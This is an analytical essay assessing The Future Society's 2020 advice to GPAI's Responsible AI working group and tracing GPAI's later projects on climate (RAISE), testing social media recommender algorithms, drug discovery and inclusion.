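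Within this remit, The Future Society wanted transparency requirements to be proportional to a system's economic impact. That spares small firms, but economic impact is a poor guide to harm. A cheap tool that helps officials decide whether to take children into care has little economic impact but can do great damage to a few families. The advice on high-stakes decisions is better. It was to judge the quality of the final decision as well as the tool's accuracy, since an accurate prediction does little good if the person using it ignores or misreads it.

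Under the first of the remaining two recommendations in this area, GPAI would connect people who write principles with those who build governance tools and those who run projects, and would start partnerships to test such tools while working on a priority problem. Under the second, it would work with the OECD to prepare governments to take part in setting standards, choose suitable governance tools, and make fiscal incentives depend on responsible conduct. As models of practical guidance, The Future Society offered New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which is short enough for officials who know little about AI, and the European Commission expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI, which the group revised after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders.

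### Who was missing

The argument for the fourth area starts with the catalogue's uneven regional figures, though the search itself probably exaggerated the imbalance. The Future Society made the same point about people with disabilities, indigenous groups, LGBTI+ people, migrants and people living in poverty, but it had no comparable numbers because the catalogue recorded where an initiative came from, not whether these groups had taken part. It also wrote that many shortlisted initiatives had struggled to gather representative input. In the case studies, for example, the IEEE's members came mostly from the United States, the EU and the UK, and its certification programme had trouble finding a globally representative panel of experts. Other initiatives had done well, including UNESCO, which received more than 50,000 comments on its draft recommendation, and the Montréal Declaration, which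 drew on discussions with over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders.

The eighth recommendation was for GPAI to spread good practice of this kind by writing an inclusion strategy with objectives and a way to track progress, encouraging open access, and helping to translate material into more languages. The ninth was for it to work with organisations such as the OECD, the WHO and UNESCO to collect the views of marginalised groups and the Global South. UNESCO and the WHO have members all over the world, but the OECD is a less obvious partner for this, since most of its members are wealthy countries. Neither recommendation called for new members from Africa or the Middle East, although the working group had none from either region.

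### Was the advice too broad?

Such wide-ranging advice is defensible because GPAI was new, its working group had barely begun to set an agenda, and a two-month study could not settle what to do about drug licensing or recommender systems. A broad set of options let the members choose, as they did in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020). Some of the proposals also depend on each other. For example, an impact assessment needs agreed definitions, and governments can't reward responsible conduct until they can measure it.

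The case against the report is that The Future Society criticised other initiatives for being too broad and lacking metrics, then produced a plan with the same faults. It did not rank its nine recommendations, estimate their cost or explain how to judge whether they had worked. It asked a working group of 30 people for five committees and up to five further taskforces or subgroups. One of those taskforces was to coordinate the drafting of an international agreement, whereas the OECD had needed more than 50 experts to prepare five general, non-binding principles.

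The breadth of the recommendations also makes the report's influence hard to judge, because almost anything GPAI did next would have matched one of the nine. The more serious fault is that The Future Society didn't rank them. By November it knew the material well enough to say which two or three to do first, and it could have done so while keeping all nine.

### Where safety appears

The report discusses safety in several places, each time as a property to check in a particular system or application. Two of the proposed system-level metrics directly concern safety, one measuring whether a system behaves as expected and the other how safely people can explore the problem the system is meant to solve. The measures for deployed applications would help to compare risks to users' safety, and the governance committee's remit includes safety and robustness alongside fairness and human rights.

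The Future Society proposed no committee on the risks of advanced AI, such as developers being unable to control systems more capable than people. The subject had come up in the research. According to the case study of the Asilomar principles, other sets of principles set aside or actively avoid longer-term issues, which postpones crucial questions indefinitely. The entry on the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many AI companies among its members, mentions a split in the AI community between near-term and long-term concerns.

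The method of choosing priorities put AI safety at a disadvantage. The SDGs describe problems such as disease and poverty, not dangers from a future technology. The feasibility factor measures whether people can apply AI to resolve an issue, which makes sense for antibiotics but is a poor fit for a risk that AI itself creates. Safety would have scored well on relevance, since the working group included people from OpenAI and DeepMind and had Stuart Russell as an observer. GPAI's experts later gave safety more prominence. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025) calls for safety and trustworthiness to be "intrinsic requirements" of AI systems and proposes further research on both.

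## What GPAI did with the advice

The working group responded in its own report for the December 2020 summit. It called three of The Future Society's four areas "especially pertinent" and took one action from each: create committees on pressing issues, create another on governance, and spread good practice on diversity and inclusion. It left out the fourth area, metrics and impact assessment, without giving a reason. But GPAI suggested that the governance committee could do some of that work by studying ways to certify, assess and audit AI systems.

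Even within the three areas, the group took up the committees but not the regular process for choosing priorities. It agreed that initiatives needed coordination and that policymakers needed training, but the only action it drew from this was the governance committee. It put off inclusion to "the medium and long term", but promised to work with the OECD, the WHO and UNESCO to hear from marginalised groups and the Global South, an idea it credited to The Future Society.

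Planning for the committees was already well advanced when The Future Society submitted its report. Two weeks earlier, on 8 November, the co-chairs had asked members which of five possible committees they wanted to join.

### From five committees to three projects

A year later, two of the five committees had their own projects, one on climate and one on social media. Work on drug discovery went ahead jointly with the pandemic subgroup. The education and governance committees had no projects.

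In the working group's 2021 report, GPAI said the group had chosen its priorities after "a process of ideation and engagement" with GPAI's Council and its organisation-wide Steering Committee. According to GPAI's 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the Steering Committee recommended that year's projects and the Council, which represented the member governments, approved them. Projects had to be practical, collaborative, within GPAI's mandate and in line with the Council's priorities.

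By 2022 the Council had three main priorities: climate and biodiversity; health, including pandemics; and AI's effects on human rights, with a focus on gender equality and inclusion. The environment and drug discovery projects fit the first two, and GPAI placed social media under human rights. Education has no obvious place on the list, which may explain why it wasn't chosen. But the group never said who had turned down education and governance, or whether too few members had volunteered for them.

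Education later moved to GPAI's working group on the future of work, which proposed a project on it for 2023. The responsible AI group kept governance and returned to it in later projects.

### The environment project

Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe led the Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE). Both had worked on the 2020 report, Chatila as a co-chair and supervisor and Miailhe as research director.

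In 2021, RAISE drew up its first product, a roadmap for governments, with the non-profit Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate. They advised governments to fund data and research for tasks such as forecasting solar power and spotting deforestation in satellite images. They also recommended considering the climate when regulating or buying AI, and building expertise in public bodies and companies.

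In 2022 the project produced three more pieces of work, which GPAI summarised in that year's report.

- **AI's own footprint.** A joint report with the OECD separated the direct effects of computing, such as its use of energy and water, from the indirect effects of AI applications. A smart electricity grid might reduce emissions, while another application might encourage people to consume more. The report called for common measurement standards and for data on more than energy and emissions.
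- **Electricity.** A self-assessment helped power companies judge whether they had the staff, data, computing and risk controls to use AI. RAISE planned similar booklets for transport, agriculture and heavy industry.
- **Biodiversity.** A third report found that most applications helped with existing conservation work, such as identifying animals in camera-trap images. It argued that AI should also help to expose the political and financial causes of biodiversity loss.

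The footprint report did some of the measurement work that the group had set aside in 2020, but only for one subject. RAISE also attracted outside support, including British funding for a catalogue of net-zero data and a partnership with the city of Toulouse on transport. This support suggests that governments were interested, but it isn't evidence that emissions fell or habitats recovered.

### A proposal to test social media algorithms

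The social media project began with recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what appears in a user's feed. They learn from what people click on, like and share, but the posts they show also influence that behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers angry political posts might see more of them, click on more of them, and end up with a more extreme feed.

It was unclear how often this happened. Some studies had found significant harmful effects, others small ones or none. Nearly all the researchers worked outside the companies and couldn't change the algorithm, so they struggled to separate its effects from users' existing tastes.

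The companies themselves can make that separation. They routinely give different versions of an algorithm to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave. In 2021 the project proposed using the same method to study terrorist and violent extremist content. If users randomly assigned version B watched much more of it than users assigned version A, the algorithm would be the likely cause. The company and outside researchers would publish the results as a scientific paper containing only totals for large groups, which would protect users' data and the company's code.

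Platforms remove terrorist content quickly, which leaves little to measure. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that researchers could use records from past experiments, which might include material the platform identified only later, or measure interest in related material such as hate speech.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues objected more broadly that recommender systems have benefits as well as harms, and that there is often no neutral version to compare them with. YouTube, for example, could hardly show every user all new videos in order of posting. Knott and colleagues accepted this, but thought the public should at least know whether a company's choice of algorithm affected the harm. That is a good reason to run the test, although finding no difference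 would not clear the company, since both versions might be equally harmful.

### From the proposal to the pilot

New Zealand's government put the project in touch with Twitter, which informally offered to run the study. It would follow the method Huszár and colleagues had used to study political content on Twitter. But Twitter wanted to combine the study with a trial of privacy software from OpenMined, an open-source community, and discussions about how to do so lapsed.

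The project also took its proposal to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had founded. Participants there asked whether users would need to give further consent and whether outside researchers would see private data. No company engineers were there to answer the technical questions. The forum's working group recommended meetings with individual companies, but as of November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of no plans for any.

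A pilot scheme did emerge in September 2022 through the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies that New Zealand and France started after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, and Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), reported that Twitter's Vijaya Gadde saw "significant potential" for better evidence. In October, RNZ asked whether the absence of the biggest platforms would weaken the effort.

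Knott and colleagues welcomed the scheme, but their study didn't need the new software, and they didn't want to wait for it while governments were already writing laws. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, announced as their report was going to press, added to the uncertainty.

GPAI's experts said the project had "successfully pushed" for such pilots, and it deserves some of the credit. Its members talked to British and New Zealand officials before the two countries' prime ministers promised research pilots in July 2022, and they helped set the objectives of the Christchurch Call's work on algorithms. But Twitter had announced its partnership with OpenMined in January, and companies in the Christchurch Call had already committed to reviewing their algorithms.

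### What the pilot found

The published audits covered LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video site Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also mentions a collaboration with Twitter during the first phase in 2023, but OpenMined did not report an audit of Twitter.

Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies, according to *OpenMined*, a page on the British government's website. The data stayed on the companies' servers, and the researchers received only the results. They also used differential privacy, a technique that makes it very hard to tell from a result whether any one person's data was included. OpenDP, which develops software for the technique, reported that the researchers could query about 70 million rows of LinkedIn data on what the algorithm had shown users.

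The researchers studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries and how different Dailymotion algorithms handled suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its content more evenly.

This was useful progress on access, since outsiders could study two companies' internal data without copying it, but it did not answer GPAI's question. The findings OpenMined listed cover what the algorithms recommended, and none concerns extremist content or changes in users' attitudes. OpenMined credited four people with writing the technical report, and GPAI had not listed any of them as working on its project.

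The group had planned to find a company in 2023 to run the original study. OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, a page that lists the group's publications up to November 2024, includes no title announcing results from such a study. The project turned to other questions. In India, it worked on having people outside the companies label political hate speech, so that the training data for content filters would be more open to scrutiny. In 2024, it published a brief on using the EU's Digital Services Act to build a public science of social media's effects. Knott and colleagues had called for such a science two years earlier, and a law that gives regulators access to company data may be a more reliable way to build it than depending on a company's goodwill.

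### Drug discovery

Yoshua Bengio and Alice Oh led the drug discovery project, which addressed the market failure in antibiotics that The Future Society had pointed to. The project recommended that governments fund research that had little commercial interest for companies, and offer financial incentives for promising drugs when the market would not pay for clinical trials. It also recommended that governments coordinate this spending and keep the resulting drugs cheap in lower-income countries. A permanent non-profit, new or existing, would manage the international work.

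In 2022 the project consulted governments, health organisations, companies and investors. Some of their comments supported the case for public money. For instance, venture capital funds usually want returns sooner than drug development can provide them. Participants also said that the Global South often supplied data without sharing in the benefits.

The group's plan for 2023 continued its work on RAISE and social media but not on drug discovery, and the OECD's list of publications includes none on drug discovery after October 2022.

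### Later projects and the recommendations they resemble

Several later projects resemble parts of the 2020 report that the group had at first postponed or ignored.

| Later work | Closest recommendation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Annual selection of projects, 2022 | 1. A process for choosing priorities | Partly: the Council's priorities replaced the four factors |
| Accountability tools for AI and the SDGs, proposed in 2022 | 4. An impact assessment method | Closely, but only as a proposal |
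| Procurement sandbox, proposed for 2023 | 5. A governance committee | Partly: it would simulate audits of AI systems in public purchasing |
| Algorithmic transparency in the public sector, 2024 | 5 and 7. Governance; training for policymakers | Partly: it advised governments on disclosing the algorithms they use |
| Scaling responsible AI solutions, 2023–24 | 6. Coordination of initiatives | Partly: it studied obstacles to growth and built a network |
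| Gender equality and diversity, 2023–24 | 8. Good inclusion practices | Closely, though it mainly advised governments |

The gender project matches the advice most closely. Its team interviewed people from marginalised groups, reviewed existing initiatives and published its recommendations in English, French and Spanish. The project also came roughly when the group had said it would turn to inclusion. But the group justified the project by citing the Council's priority on human rights and did not mention The Future Society's advice.

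The OECD's list includes no publication from the procurement sandbox. The work on scaling seems to have grown out of a proposed "deployment challenge & fund", but the list mentions no fund. GPAI's SAFE project on generative AI is not among the responsible AI group's projects for 2024, and none of the nine recommendations called for it.

The group made slower progress in diversifying its own membership. By 2022 it had grown from 30 experts to 64, in 25 countries, none of them in Africa. It reported that 40% of its members were women, the same share as in 2020, and again promised to increase that share.

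### How much was due to the report

The best evidence that the recommendations had influence is the group's statement that it used them as an input. The group called The Future Society's work "extremely useful" and directly credited that work for two of the group's plans on inclusion.

The Future Society proposed a committee on climate change and biodiversity. The group's November 2020 report mentioned only climate change, but a year later the committee's name included biodiversity. The group may have returned to the original proposal, although the Council's interest in biodiversity explains the change equally well.

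The evidence for a limited effect is stronger. The co-chairs had raised the idea of committees before there was a draft, and the group had picked the first four themes. Some members were also natural advocates for work on social media. Alistair Knott and Kate Hannah worked in New Zealand, whose government was already leading the Christchurch Call. They led the project with Dino Pedreschi in 2021.

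The group's later reports suggest the same. In 2021 the group described the five committees without mentioning The Future Society's study. In 2022 it traced its efforts on RAISE, social media and drug discovery to work done in 2021. But it credited its pandemic project to the catalogue it had commissioned in 2020, which came from The Future Society's other report. The group updated that catalogue, began turning it into an online repository and searched it for initiatives to work with. Five teams that modelled the spread of disease then agreed to collaborate.

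The 2022 plenary report also listed three areas where the responsible AI group saw the most need for action. They are nearly the same as the three kinds of initiative in the 2020 call for proposals, which ranged from ethics in practice to audits, so the group's agenda on these subjects changed little after the 2020 report.

OECD's *GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021* (2021), a post by the co-chairs, named Miailhe, then president of The Future Society, as a leader of RAISE. He could therefore have applied what he learned from the survey to the project without any document recording it. The Future Society, as contractor, had also recommended a climate committee whose project he went on to lead. There is no sign that he planned this, and the group favoured the theme anyway, but his dual role is another reason not to treat the project as independent confirmation of the advice.

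The report probably helped the group to organise ideas it already had and present them at the summit. The group would very likely have worked on climate and social media without the report. There is stronger evidence that the report influenced the group's work on inclusion, where the group acknowledged the advice, but the main inclusion project began more than two years later and had the Council's backing.

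### The record after GPAI joined the OECD

GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI in mid-2024. The responsible AI group finished reports it had already planned, with a disclaimer that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them. An OECD page lists six of the group's projects from the 2024 work plan: RAISE, social media, gender and diversity, scaling, algorithmic transparency, and digital ecosystems for communities. The page still describes them as under way, but its newest publications are from November 2024, so it is weak evidence that any of the projects was active in 2026.

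In May 2025, the OECD republished The Future Society's report and posted GPAI's *Social Media Governance project* (2025), a summary of the previous year's work. The OECD keeps the 2020 report in an archive of expert reports, so its republication is not evidence that governments had adopted the advice.

Most of the available assessments of GPAI's work come from GPAI itself. In the 2022 plenary report, GPAI defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the SDGs. The "Impact" entry for drug discovery listed recommendations, an awareness campaign and an outline for a new international initiative, but no outcomes of that work.

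The experts identified weak ties with member governments as one reason their work might have little effect. They made closer ties their "overarching priority" for 2023 and asked governments to adopt individual projects. Knott and colleagues had also wanted closer ties, with civil servants regularly taking part in GPAI's projects. GPAI had chosen its experts mainly for their technical knowledge, but the social media team spent its second year lobbying companies and officials.

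The OECD claims that the social media work influenced the development of the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but does not say which provisions the work affected.
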